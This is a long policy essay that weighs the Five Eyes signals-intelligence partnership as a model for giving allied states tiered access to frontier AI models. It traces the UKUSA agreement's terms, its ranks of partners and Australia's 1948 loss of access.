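# Five Eyes intelligence sharing as a model for tiered allied access to frontier AI

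## The Five Eyes bargain and the proposal to copy it for AI

The Five Eyes is an intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The United States produces most of the intelligence the group shares and gives the other four members much deeper access than any other ally gets. In return, the four share what they collect, integrate their agencies closely with America's, and follow common security rules.

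Since 2023, American legislators, researchers and finally the leaders of the G7 have discussed a similar arrangement for artificial intelligence. A few companies, the strongest of them American, build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most American allies have nothing comparable. An inner circle of allies with deep access to American models might not need to build its own. Judging whether that would work, and how much dependence and resentment it would bring, requires looking at both AI and how the intelligence bargain has held up since 1946.

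### The partnership and its vocabulary

The partnership grew out of codebreaking in the Second World War. Britain and the United States signed the founding agreement, now called UKUSA, on 5 March 1946, and over the next ten years they added appendices that also covered dealings with Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to *UKUSA Agreement Release* from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. Signals intelligence is what an agency learns by intercepting and decoding communications and other electronic signals, as Britain did with German Enigma messages. Under the revised text in NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955), the two founders exchange nearly all of it by default.

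The Americans had a practical reason to be generous. Caspar Weinberger, a former defence secretary, observed that the United States had neither the opportunity nor the resources to collect everything it needed alone. Kim and Perlin (2019), in *Newly Disclosed NSA Documents Shed Further Light on Five Eyes Alliance*, quote the remark alongside NSA papers that they helped obtain through a lawsuit.

The United States calls the four other members second parties. That status can include direct access to NSA computer systems, which Britain's signals agency, GCHQ, had by 1985. The two agencies also placed analysts in each other's headquarters. Even second-party analysts working at the NSA could not see everything. In a 2006 notice to employees, which later leaked, the NSA explained its policy on when to show them material marked NOFORN, or closed to foreigners (The Intercept, *What's the Policy on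 Sharing NOFORN With Second Party Integrees?*, 2018).

A third party is a state outside the five that exchanges signals intelligence with them on narrower terms. The NSA draws up a tailored agreement for each mission rather than sharing with third parties generally, according to Meals's *Chef's Choice* (2018), a leaked 2003 column by the agency's deputy director for signals intelligence. Third parties mostly want American technology and global reach, and they offer geography, regional knowledge and languages in return, an NSA official said in an interview published as ACLU's *Third Party Relationships*. The exchange can be unequal. Around 2013, a direction-finding site in Turkey helped the United States and the second parties obtain about 400,000 location fixes a year, while Turkey received about 5,000 from the network its site contributed to.

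Originator control is the rule that whoever produced a piece of intelligence decides who else may see or use it. *Application of Dissemination Controls*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires recipients within the American agencies to get the originator's permission before passing on marked material or taking legal or operational action on it. Between states, the rule works mostly through trust. In 2010 the British government fought in court to keep seven paragraphs about American intelligence on Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantanamo detainee, out of a published judgment. According to the statements collected in the Foreign & Commonwealth Office's *Binyam Mohamed case* (2010), the Court of Appeal upheld the principle and ordered publication only because an American court had already made the substance public. The US government called the decision "not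 helpful".

### What access to a frontier model can mean

Access to a frontier model is much harder to define than access to an intelligence report, which means being able to read it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that the field has not yet agreed on what "access" means for different users. It can be divided into five levels, each of which lets an ally do more and leaves the provider able to prevent less, though the order is rough in one place.

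The bottom tier is the public product. An ally's ministries and companies use the model through a chat window or a programming interface, like any other customer. They can use it to write software, analyse documents and build services. The developer keeps the model on computers that it or a cloud company controls, an arrangement called hosted access, so it can log what users do, refuse some requests and close accounts. The developer's government can also restrict access. In June 2026 an American export-control directive required the developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* explains that the company could not check nationality in real time, so Anthropic suspended both models for everyone until Washington lifted the controls.

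Restricted models come next. A developer offers them only to approved users because their abilities, for example in hacking, look dangerous. An ally's banks, power companies or cyber agencies can use such a model to find holes in their own systems before an attacker does, which gives the ally a real advantage over countries without it. Anthropic runs a programme of this kind, Project Glasswing, for Mythos. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had planned to add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. But these models too stay on hosted computers. The developer picks the users one by one and can drop any of them, and the US Commerce Department can still withdraw access.

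Pre-release testing lets an ally learn about a model, whereas hosted access lets it use one. An outside body examines the model before the developer makes it generally available, so a government can learn what is coming and warn its own agencies. How much it learns depends on how much access the developer gives the testers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, testers send queries and see only the answers. Grey-box access gives them a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access lets them see everything, including the training data. The paper is about private evaluators, but the scale fits a government institute just as well. The provider chooses which version is tested, how much access testers get and when the testing happens.

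The provider's government can also interfere with testing. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported in October that the White House had backed down from a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. The ladder's ranking is also least exact for testing, because testers may see more of a model, and sooner, than ordinary users, but a ministry that wanted to defend its networks tomorrow would prefer the hosted model.

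The biggest jump comes when an ally holds the model weights on its own computers. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer. The ally could give the model secrets it would never send to an American company, retrain it for its own purposes, remove its safeguards, and keep using it after a quarrel with Washington. The developer can still withhold the next model, which matters because the ally's copy will soon be outdated, and the developer's government can restrict the chips the ally needs to run it. But nobody can recall the copy, and the developer can no longer see what the ally does with it. Thieves can also target the ally's computers as well as the developer's. Hurel and colleagues list model theft among seven kinds of security risk from giving outsiders access, and they order the risks partly by depth of access.

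The highest level of access is a share in training and governing the model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches one version, a US-led public-private partnership in which the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training runs together. An ally would have some say over what to train and who may use it. Its engineers would also learn how to train frontier models, and the United States could not take that knowledge back with an export directive. How much the United States could still block would depend on the voting rules and on which country hosted the computers. It would still have leverage through chips, since access to them is a main incentive for joining.

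The disputes of 2026 were mainly about hosted models and testing. But in signals intelligence, second parties receive the material itself and keep it in their own files, which is closer to holding weights. So anyone who invokes the Five Eyes as a model for AI should say which level of access they mean.

### The proposal

In November 2023 Mike Gallagher, a Republican, and Ro Khanna, a Democrat, introduced the Five AIs Act in Congress, the most literal attempt to extend the Five Eyes to AI. The bill would build on the existing intelligence programme with a new partnership on AI (The Washington Times, 2023). The Pentagon would set up a working group of the five countries. Its tasks would include sharing advice on faster procurement, sourcing AI systems jointly and using commercial AI to help the five countries' forces and intelligence services work together, according to the text recorded as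 Emerging Technology Observatory's *Five AIs Act 2024* (2024).

The sponsors also carried over something very like originator control. Each country would keep control, under its own export laws, of any knowledge or technical data it produced in a joint project, according to *New legislation seeks to help Five Eyes alliance jointly accelerate artificial intelligence* (Vincent, 2023). That rule is sensible for partners who all produce something, but it offers much less to a partner mainly interested in a model that someone else has built.

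By June 2026 that was the interest that mattered. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* reported talks on giving "trusted partners", which could be companies as well as states, access to cutting-edge American systems, partly so that they could build stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China. According to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*, partners would have to belong to a defined circle of trust and accept conditions of use and oversight that suited the United States. This is recognisably the Five Eyes bargain of deep access in exchange for common rules, but for a different set of countries. Copying the Five Eyes does not settle whom to admit, since the G7 excludes two of its members, Australia and New Zealand, and includes France, Germany, Italy and Japan, which are all listed as third parties in an NSA document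 from about 2012, ACLU's *Approved SIGINT Partners and FAD FY 12 CCP Funding of Partners*.

It is also not obvious why the leader would share. Weinberger's reason was need, but the United States does not need New Zealand's help to train a model the way it needed listening posts in the Pacific. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* separates altruistic motives, such as growth in poorer countries, from geopolitical ones, such as a state with frontier companies sharing to win cooperation on AI governance or advance its own interests. Sharing with an inner circle of rich allies would need a geopolitical motive.

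The proposal consists of four claims: that the leader can safely give a few allies access, that those allies gain enough to forgo building their own frontier models, that the access will last, and that the allies left out will tolerate the arrangement.

Safety depends heavily on the level of access. When the developer hosts the model, it can enforce its own rules because it can see how the ally uses the model and cut off access. Once an ally holds the weights, the United States has to rely on that ally's guards, clerks and network administrators, as it does when it shares intelligence. But the controls that make access safe for the provider also make it a poor substitute for owning a model. An ally has good reason to give up its own programme if it gets weights or a vote, but much less reason if it gets an account that Washington can close.

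The second claim is also ambiguous, because an ally might forgo its own models either by promising not to build them, as a condition of entry, or because it cannot afford them. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, an interview with a Carnegie fellow, puts the cost of a joint frontier effort by a group of allied democracies at around $500 billion over four years. A country the size of New Zealand could not spend that much alone, so its promise not to would be empty, but the same promise from the larger allies acting together would mean something.

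The Five Eyes offers no precedent for such a promise. The UKUSA agreement never required its members to give up collecting intelligence. One appendix in the NSA text rejects a one-sided allocation of major tasks as a main principle, calling it "undesirable and impracticable". Another, on cooperation in wartime, leaves each party free to set up its own organisation and take on any task relevant to its national interests. The smaller members also kept collecting intelligence. In 2013 Australia was solely responsible for reporting on several targets in its region, including Indonesia. The allies contribute this work in return for shared intelligence, so an ally that gave up building AI would need something else to contribute in return for access.

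In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht warns middle powers against building their own models at all costs. He recommends modest national models below the frontier, plus a layered and diverse set of deals to import the best ones. This argument supports buying access but does not fully support joining an inner circle, since a country that depends on one patron has no diversity of supply.

The UKUSA agreement offers little guarantee of lasting access on paper, because either side may end it at any time on notice. It has survived for eighty years, presumably because both sides kept finding it useful. Access to AI has been less reliable so far. The cut-off of June 2026 reportedly reached the other Five Eyes countries, and even the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty*. The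 controls were gone by the end of the month, but Five Eyes membership had apparently brought no exemption. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) concludes more generally that siding with a great power does not guarantee access to its best models in a crisis, when an ally would want them most.

Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* expects the United States to keep widely selling AI that is below the frontier but to become more selective about its most advanced systems, offering different partners different capabilities on different terms. Countries outside the arrangement would therefore still get some access, as third parties do in intelligence sharing, but it is doubtful that they would settle for this. In July 2026 the European Commission was asking for access to Mythos while insisting that its laws were not up for negotiation,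 and an Emirati official told Axios that trusted partners should help set the controls rather than have them imposed. Excluded states can also download open-weight models, many of the best of which are Chinese, whereas third parties in signals intelligence mostly had no comparable alternative. RUSI expects more states to use open-weight models if Washington keeps tightening access to American ones.

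## The UKUSA agreement: what is shared and on what conditions

The Five Eyes operates under a written agreement whose terms are now mostly public. In June 2010 the NSA and GCHQ released papers from 1940 to 1956, which the NSA announced in *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010). Censors redacted long stretches of the appendices but left the main clauses almost intact.

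### From wartime codebreaking to a standing agreement

During the Second World War, the US Army and the US Navy each built their own relationships with the British and with Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to the NSA. The deal that set the pattern, which historians call BRUSA, came in 1943 between the US War Department and the Government Code and Cypher School, the British codebreaking organisation that later became GCHQ. It included rules for exchanging staff and joint regulations for handling sensitive material, according to a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center.

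The two countries were not obliged to continue sharing signals intelligence after the war. In September 1945 the secretaries of state, war and the navy advised President Truman to continue. Their letter, quoted by the political scientist James Igoe Walsh in *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing* (2007), called the wartime results "very profitable" and pointed to the disturbed state of the world. Truman agreed. By 1 November the Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board, which was in charge of American signals intelligence, had approved a draft together with representatives of its British counterpart, the London Signal Intelligence Board (LSIB). The American board's draft, *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945), is only seven pages long and cancels every earlier agreement in the field. The two sides signed the agreement in March 1946.

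In May 1955 the boards decided that the appendices needed a general revision, and by October 1956 the NSA and GCHQ had informally agreed a new version of the whole agreement. The new version survives in a file that opens with LSIB's *Amendment No. 4 to the Appendices to the UKUSA Agreement* (1955). A covering letter explains that the United States had since set up the NSA and that much of the detail was out of date. The officials preferred amending the old agreement to negotiating a new one, and they changed as little as they could. But they reworded the opening to commit the two countries as a whole, not just the organisations represented on the boards. They also left policy to the boards but now let the directors of the NSA and GCHQ settle technical matters between themselves by letter and signal. The covering letter warns against trying to "over-formalise" these dealings.

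The clauses on exchange have nearly the same wording in the 1945 draft and the 1956 revision. Neither side seems to have wanted to renegotiate them after a decade of daily use.

### What the two founders exchange

The parties exchange the products of six operations on foreign communications:

1. collecting traffic, meaning the intercepted messages themselves
2. acquiring communications documents and equipment, such as a codebook or a cipher machine
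3. traffic analysis, which draws conclusions from who is transmitting to whom, when and how, without reading the message
4. cryptanalysis, or breaking codes and ciphers
5. decryption and translation
6. acquiring information about how foreign communications are organised, including their procedures and equipment

Under UKUSA, exchange is unrestricted on all work that either side undertakes, unless one party asks to exclude something and the other agrees. Both also commit to keeping such exceptions to "the absolute minimum". Many intelligence-sharing arrangements, as Walsh notes, cover only some topics. On paper, neither UKUSA founder can withhold a set of decrypted telegrams as too delicate to share without the other's agreement, and asking for that agreement means admitting that the telegrams exist.

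The rule for sharing methods is weaker. The parties also exchange information on how they carry out the six operations, but either may withhold a method without the other's consent when its "special interests" require it. The withholding party must notify the other and describe what it is withholding well enough to convey its significance, but it decides for itself whether the description is adequate. Britain therefore had a firmer claim to the communications the Americans read than to the methods they used to read them. The same distinction arises with AI models.

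An appendix to the 1956 version sets out how the agencies apply the principle. Each supplies the other "continuously, currently, and without request" with all its raw traffic, finished intelligence and technical material. It also tells the other about its priorities and its existing and planned facilities. Sharing the raw traffic matters a great deal because it lets a partner redo the analysis and check the conclusions, rather than take the analyst's word for them.

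All this copying took a lot of labour. NSA's *Tabular Comparison of Appendices to U.S.-British COMINT Agreement* shows that the 1946 appendices allowed the parties to cut back the exchange by mutual agreement if it tied up too many of their staff. The 1948 appendices replaced that provision with a general right to review the arrangements.

The promise covers only communications intelligence. The two sides exchange other material, which the officials called "collateral", if it helps with the technical work and does not harm national interests. Each side must notify the other and get its consent each time before giving intercepted material to anyone who would exploit it commercially. Under another clause, an agency that receives a device or technique may have to pay royalties on it even if the agency supplying it does not.

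### Whose communications count as foreign

The scope of the exchange depends on how the agreement defines "foreign" communications. In the 1945 draft, these are communications of the government, armed forces, parties or agencies of a foreign country, or of anyone acting for them, together with other communications that may contain information of military, political or economic value. By 1956 this last category covered messages from a foreign country's nationals "which may contain information of value", with no limit on the kind of value. Censors have blacked out a few words at this point in both versions.

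The agreement defines a foreign country as any country except the United States and the members of the British Commonwealth, whether or not Britain and the United States recognise its government. The 1945 draft also exempts the British Empire by name. France, Norway and, later, West Germany were therefore foreign in the same sense as the Soviet Union. The founders could collect these allies' messages and exchange the results under the agreement, as some of the allies later learned.

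The released clauses of the UKUSA agreement exclude American and Commonwealth communications from the exchange, but they contain no promise not to intercept them. AP's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published* went further when the papers came out in 2010, describing the agreement as a secret deal not to spy on one another. Under the released clauses, a British intercept of an American telegram would have fallen outside the agreement without clearly breaking it. Walsh, writing while the text was still secret, reported an apparent understanding that the two countries would not recruit each other's nationals as agents or run covert political operations against each other, but could not tell whether it also covered interception. A promise not to intercept may exist in a separate agreement or in one of the redacted passages.

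The Commonwealth exemption had become awkward by 1956 because the Commonwealth then included India and Pakistan, which nobody proposed to bring into the inner circle. In the revised list of definitions, the entry for "British Commonwealth" is empty, and the Americans propose in a footnote that the British write it.

### Outsiders and secrecy about the agreement

The agreement also says that neither the United States nor Britain may act with a third party, such as a Scandinavian intelligence service, on communications intelligence until the other agrees that the action is advisable. The country seeking to act may then proceed as it thinks best and need not disclose precisely which channels it uses, but it must make the results available to its partner.

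These clauses protect sources, because each new partner could leak secrets. They also prevent either founder from trading the other's intelligence for favours elsewhere, and they make an outsider's access to one founder depend partly on the other's goodwill.

The agreement was secret. The 1945 draft forbade revealing its existence to any third party, and the 1956 revision added the exception "unless otherwise agreed". Even Australia's prime minister, Gough Whitlam, reportedly did not know of the agreement until 1973, so he could not have weighed its benefits and drawbacks before then.

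### The security rules

Unrestricted exchange makes each country's secrets only as safe as the other's staff and offices, so the founders needed common security rules before they could share so much. The British proposed a set of security regulations, and the Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board (1945) recorded at the November meeting that one of the tasks was to obtain, copy and distribute them.

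The result was a shared minimum standard. Under NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946), a draft from the week before the signing, common regulations would be the basis of all rules either country issued on the security and dissemination of communication intelligence, though each ministry or department could adapt the wording. By 1948 each side had to send the other its national regulations so that both could check that the two sets matched.

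The appendices sort material by how much damage its loss would cause. Special Intelligence came mainly from breaking codes. Traffic Intelligence came from the external features of messages, such as call signs, headings and signal direction, and from some low-grade ciphers. Each category had its own codeword, so readers in either country knew how to handle the document. Under the 1956 revision, either board could have a codeword replaced if it thought this necessary.

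Some of the strictest rules applied to people. In peacetime, anyone who currently received or produced Special or Traffic Intelligence was to avoid work in which a third party might force them to answer questions. In wartime, those with Special Intelligence were to avoid missions that might end in capture. The 1948 version added a waiting period of one year for people who had left Special Intelligence work and three months for those who had left Traffic Intelligence work. Special authority could override these rules. The duty of silence had no time limit, and everyone else had to keep it even if a prominent person talked about codebreaking on the radio.

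The officials knew that intelligence is useful only if it reaches people who can act on it. The 1956 revision therefore permits urgent transmission of some lower-classified material unencrypted when no secure channel is available. Wherever possible, the sender should word the message as an ordinary operational order that nobody could trace to an intercept.

### How Canada, Australia and New Zealand came in

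Statewatch's *National Archive publishes details of the 1946 UKUSA agreement for first time* dates Canada's entry to 1948 and that of Australia and New Zealand to 1956, and describes all three as junior partners throughout. But all three had already worked with the British and the Americans during the war, and the November 1945 draft covered their place in the system in a section headed "The Dominions", the term then used for Britain's self-governing partners. London and Washington wrote the terms before any of the three formally joined.

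Canada, Australia and New Zealand were not parties to the agreement, but they were not third parties either. The meaning of this status varied by country, as the 1956 revision shows.

| Country | Standing | How the American board could deal with it | Who approved recipients there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Party | Directly, through LSIB | LSIB |
| Canada | Neither party nor third party | After first hearing LSIB's views | Either board |
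| Australia and New Zealand | Neither party nor third party | Only through LSIB or with its prior approval | LSIB |
| Countries outside the Commonwealth | Third party | Only with LSIB's agreement | Both boards jointly |

Canada's better position was presumably due partly to geography, since it lay between the United States and the Soviet Union and the Americans had their own reasons to work with it directly. Australia and New Zealand dealt with the Americans through the British.

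The three Commonwealth partners also received less than the two founders, who shared everything with each other unless they had agreed to exclude it. An appendix in the same LSIB file reverses that default for the Commonwealth countries. Neither founder would pass the other's intelligence to a Commonwealth partner without the other's consent, apart from agreed exceptions. The partners would get only technical material that was relevant to their tasks or that the founders otherwise agreed to share. The director of the NSA or of GCHQ would decide what was relevant, and the agency that had produced the material could attach further restrictions, so originator control applied even among the five allies.

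In return, the three had to give formal assurances that they would keep to the clauses on third parties, dissemination and commercial use. They also had to unequivocally accept the IRSIG handling regulations, and Britain's continued collaboration depended on their following them. The appendix thus gave the founders written grounds for reducing a member's access. Australia lost some access after 1948, as did New Zealand after 1985 over a quite different dispute.

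The appendix names only Canada, Australia and New Zealand as collaborating countries, and Britain agreed not to approach any other Commonwealth country without first getting American views. India was therefore neither a third party nor a partner. The inner circle only ever included part of the Commonwealth, and from early on it had at least three ranks: the two founders, then Canada, then Australia and New Zealand.

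The Defence Signals Branch in Melbourne was at first a joint British, Australian and New Zealand organisation with an integrated staff. It belonged to the Australian defence department, but GCHQ controlled its technical work. LSIB agreed its tasks with the Australian and New Zealand authorities, and GCHQ had to notify the NSA before any new task was settled. The NSA worked directly with Melbourne on tasks that the NSA judged to be part of the collaboration. The officials contrasted this with Canada's centre in Ottawa, which was purely national.

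Exchange between the NSA and Melbourne was supposed to be complete, except that each could withhold material "at its discretion" in special circumstances. The founders had not allowed each other to withhold finished products in this way. The NSA had already sent liaison officers to Melbourne, and Melbourne would send its own to the NSA "when it is in a position to do so".

### Working as one system

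The released appendices to the UKUSA agreement suggest a looser division of labour than the regional one often described, in which Britain covers Europe and much of Africa, Australia its own part of Asia, and New Zealand the western Pacific. The exact assignments are classified, and Walsh, without access to the text, thought that the agreement itself had allotted each party a region. In 1946 the founders aimed at all possible division of labour and gradually fuller integration, which they would put off until they had better communications links. By 1948 they had more links but had lowered their aims, declaring that neither side could accept fixed commitments because its own government might suddenly want something else.

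The two parties settled on an informal division of tasks that either could change. A party that took on a task would send the other its results, by radio if necessary. If it had to give the task up, it would tell the other as soon as possible and try to keep intercepting any signals that only it could hear. The parties still exchanged all raw traffic unless one chose to forgo it. This arrangement avoided much duplicated work without leaving either party helpless if the other stopped.

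The agencies had exclusive telecommunications circuits and shared cryptographic equipment for their joint traffic. They also used common terminology and layouts, so an analyst in one country could use a report from another without having it rewritten, and they had plans to relocate units in an emergency. Each country kept a senior liaison officer in the other. Liaison officers normally had unrestricted access to the parts of the host agency that produced communications intelligence, except areas with material excluded from the exchange. Specialists could also join the other side's units. Common markings showed who could read each document, and the marking that reserved documents for Australian, Canadian, New Zealand, British and American eyes only gave the Five Eyes its name.

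Australian officers still work inside partner agencies, and Australia and the United States jointly use Pine Gap, an intelligence base in central Australia, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Five Eyes and the Perils of an Asymmetric Alliance*. The NOFORN marking was still an obstacle to this integration when *Beyond NOFORN* (Corbett and Danoy, 2022) recommended that American agencies stop applying it to Five Eyes representatives who work inside them.

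In return, the smaller members contribute mainly their locations. The Soviet Union was far from the United States and hard to enter, so American agencies needed listening posts and airfields in the Arctic, Europe and Asia. Walsh explains that British territories and former colonies provided many of them. Britain also brought large and experienced intelligence agencies when American officials thought their own signals budget was too small for Europe. Canada offered Arctic territory. Australia had the Melbourne centre and, later, the site at Pine Gap. New Zealand contributed staff to Melbourne and later ran its own listening stations. Statewatch also mentions GCHQ's presence in Cyprus, which monitors the Middle East.

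Some of these contributions were replaceable. Walsh points out that the Americans could also find sites in other friendly countries, and that British agencies duplicated American work more than the West Germans did. A well-placed listening post gave an ally some bargaining power, but less if another ally had a suitable site nearby.

### Why the sharing has held

An intelligence agency can cheat its partners without much fear of discovery. According to Walsh, a sender can make things up, withhold what it knows, or exaggerate how good its sources are, and a recipient can pass the material to somebody else or lose it to a spy in its own ranks. A state that breaks its word in trade or arms control risks its reputation, but in intelligence sharing the victim can hardly complain in public without giving away the secret.

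Walsh's answer is a hierarchy in which a dominant state takes the right to interpret the agreement, monitors how its partners carry it out, and punishes breaches without the partners having a right to retaliate. The weaker states accept this because they get intelligence, money or protection they could not otherwise have, and because the dominant state accepts some limits on its own conduct. Supervision takes a lot of resources, so the dominant state should insist on it only when the partner has a lot to offer, could do serious damage by cheating, and cannot be trusted to comply.

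West Germany is the clearest case. After the war Reinhard Gehlen, who had run the German army's intelligence on the eastern front, rebuilt his organisation under American supervision. The Americans valued its knowledge of the Soviet forces but feared that former Nazis on its staff were open to blackmail, that Soviet agents had infiltrated it, and that Germany might make a separate deal with Moscow to reunify. So the CIA paid for much of the work, put its own people in every department, received all the reports and insisted on knowing who the staff were. In the Oxford Research Group interview *Intelligence Sharing*, Walsh explained that this let the Americans monitor their partner closely and threaten to withdraw support. Direct control ended only after West Germany had joined NATO.

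Walsh found a milder hierarchy in the British case. American officials thought Britain's aims were close to their own and saw less need to supervise it. But the United States had leverage because it paid far more of the cost of the joint system, and American staff at British sites had direct access to most of the raw intercepts. Common rules on dissemination reduced the risk of leaks. The arrangement also restrained the Americans, because London would have taken obvious withholding as a sign that Washington no longer took British interests seriously.

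The documents released three years after Walsh's article only partly fit this account. The clauses are almost symmetrical between the two founders. Each needs the other's consent to exclude intelligence or deal with third parties, and either can end the agreement on notice. The text gives the United States no right to interpret the rules alone. The two countries can monitor each other closely because they exchange raw traffic and give liaison officers access, which makes cheating harder. American dominance over Britain came from money and size, and the text does not reflect it.

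The terms for Australia and New Zealand seem to fit Walsh's theory much better. Others judged what material was relevant to them, GCHQ had technical control of their joint centre, and their access depended on obeying rules they had not written. But Britain was directly above them, and the United States exercised a good deal of its influence through London, so UKUSA began with something closer to two dominant states than the single one in Walsh's model.

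Other writers put trust or shared identity first. The NSA credits "decades of trust and teamwork", though an agency can be expected to praise its closest partners. The Belfer Center paper cites common geopolitical interests, democratic values and complementary strengths. Ryan Bock's University of Maryland dissertation, *Bilateral Intelligence Cooperation*, challenges Walsh most directly. It tested Walsh's kind of explanation against one based on democracies recognising each other as democracies. In both of the cases Bock examined, mutual recognition did well as an explanation and deliberate hierarchy did not. According to a *Book Review* (2010) published by the CIA, Walsh's later book, *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing* (2010), found mixed support for its four hypotheses, one of which was that an imbalance of power is necessary but not sufficient for hierarchy.

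However, democracy cannot explain why the Five Eyes includes only these five countries, since France, Norway and Denmark were also democracies and stayed outside. A common language, the wartime partnership and ties to Britain match the membership better, but the five countries share all of these, so it is hard to say which of them determined it.

Trust does explain one feature of the founders' agreement that hierarchy does not. A party that withholds a method decides alone how much to reveal about what it is withholding, and the released text provides for no inspector, arbitrator or penalty. People do not usually accept such terms with someone they expect to cheat. That trust could also survive a serious breach. The exchange continued after the discovery that Soviet agents had penetrated the British civil service and scientific establishment in the 1940s. American officials, Walsh explains,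 saw penetration as a problem they all shared. When Canada's prime minister told Truman in September 1945 about Soviet spying in Britain and Canada, Truman replied that there must be something similar in the United States. Australia, which had less to offer and ranked lower, later met a much harsher response to its own leaks.

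## Australia after 1948 and New Zealand after 1985: members that lost access

Two members of the Five Eyes have lost access to American intelligence for years. In 1948 the United States stopped sending classified information to Australia, where Soviet spies had been obtaining secrets. In 1985 it cut military cooperation and intelligence sharing with New Zealand, which had refused to admit ships that might carry nuclear weapons. Australia reformed its security as its allies wanted and New Zealand kept its ban, but both are members today.

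### The embargo on Australia

Australia's access was growing before Australia lost it. *Makin to Chifley*, a 1947 cable from the Australian ambassador in Washington to Prime Minister Ben Chifley, reports that a State Department official read out a long document on what classified military information Australia could request and on what conditions. The official would not hand over a copy but let the Australians take notes. By October an American committee had approved the release of some guided missile research, covering the instruments and operating methods of long-range test sites. In a second *Makin to Chifley* cable, the ambassador expected approval soon for information on the missiles themselves.

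Australia wanted this material because it was building a rocket range with Britain at Woomera, in South Australia. Much of what Britain knew about missiles came from the United States, so the British needed American permission to pass it on.

Meanwhile, American and British codebreakers were working on Soviet intelligence telegrams in the operation later known as Venona. They had broken a small number of the messages sent between Moscow and the Soviet embassy in Canberra from 1943 to 1948. Horner, the official historian of Australia's security service, writes in *The ‘fourth arm’ of Australia’s defence* that these pointed to about a dozen Australians who had supplied the embassy with information. The Sydney Review of Books puts the number of decoded cables at about 200. Many were incomplete, and the Soviets used cover names, so the codebreakers could often tell that someone was leaking without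 knowing who. One person they could identify was Ian Milner, a former officer of the Department of External Affairs who had since moved to the United Nations in New York.

In February 1948 Sir Percy Sillitoe, the head of MI5, Britain's security service, flew to Australia to warn Chifley. Sillitoe wanted him to replace the Commonwealth Investigation Service, which was then responsible for catching spies but, in Horner's judgement, lacked the skills to do it. Sillitoe could not reveal the source of his evidence, because the Americans and the British did not want Moscow to learn that they were reading its telegrams. Chifley, asked to replace the service without knowing that source, declined.

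By the middle of 1948 the United States had cut off Australia's access to classified information. The ban covered much more than missiles. In April 1949 Sir Frederick Shedden, the permanent head of the Australian defence department, complained to the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, that it was hampering defence planning in the Pacific, where Australia had agreed to carry more of the Commonwealth's burden. The ban had also disrupted the training of Australian scientists in British laboratories, according to the State Department's record of the conversation, *Sir Frederick Shedden's Appointment with The Secretary* (1949).

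The American ban also hindered Australia's work with Britain, its closest partner. Britain still wanted to cooperate, but it could not easily teach Australians missile research while leaving out everything it had learned from the Americans. At one point American officials threatened to stop sharing with Britain too, because they feared that a scientific exchange programme would leak. Originator control therefore made Britain help enforce the embargo, whether or not it liked the policy.

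Britain kept up its own security cooperation with Australia. MI5 continued to advise the Australians, and the rocket project went on. The British also spent much of 1948 trying to get Australia back into American favour, which they could do only if Chifley changed his mind.

### How ASIO came about

In June 1948 Sillitoe got permission to tell Chifley about the source. When Chifley was in London the next month, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, told him that the evidence came from intercepted Soviet telegrams. Chifley then agreed to let two MI5 officers, Roger Hollis and Robert Hemblys-Scales, help with an investigation in Australia. The officers still could not tell most of the ministers and officials they met what the investigation was based on.

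In August, newly decoded telegrams identified Francis Bernie, who had worked from 1944 to 1946 as a secretary and typist in the office of H. V. Evatt, the attorney-general. Bernie had given information to a member of the Australian Communist Party, who passed it to the Soviet embassy. On 20 September Chifley agreed to set up a security organisation modelled on MI5.

Parliament knew almost nothing of this. On 1 October a member asked Chifley whether the United States was reluctant to share secret atomic research with Australia, and whether this was because two opposition leaders had disclosed confidential documents in the House (Hansard, *House of Representatives*, 1948). Chifley knew about the telegrams by then but could not discuss them in public.

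Chifley also put off founding the new service, because Evatt was abroad and because he wanted to make one last appeal to the Americans to release classified information, which they refused. On 7 February 1949 he met three ministers and several officials in Canberra, with three MI5 officers present, and they agreed on the outline of the service. Chifley announced it to parliament on 2 March. Its first head, Justice Geoffrey Reed of the Supreme Court of South Australia, later named it the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation, or ASIO.

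A month later Shedden was in Washington to ask for an end to the ban. He told Acheson that there were no leaks in the defence organisation, that Reed belonged to no party, and that MI5 expected Australian safeguards to equal Britain's once ASIO was running. This last assurance was weaker than either man could have known, because Soviet agents were then working inside the British Foreign Office. Acheson asked when ASIO would be functioning. Shedden admitted that Reed had only begun choosing staff, but pointed out that military intelligence and the Commonwealth Investigation Service, the body MI5 had come to Australia to get rid of, had already vetted people and compiled files.

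Shedden had planned to visit Washington later in the year, when he would have more to report, but Chifley overruled him for political reasons. While Shedden was there trying to regain Australia's access, an American diplomat told him that Attlee had written to President Truman, and the British defence minister to the American defence secretary, about Australia's security. Shedden told Acheson that the Australian government could not have known of these letters.

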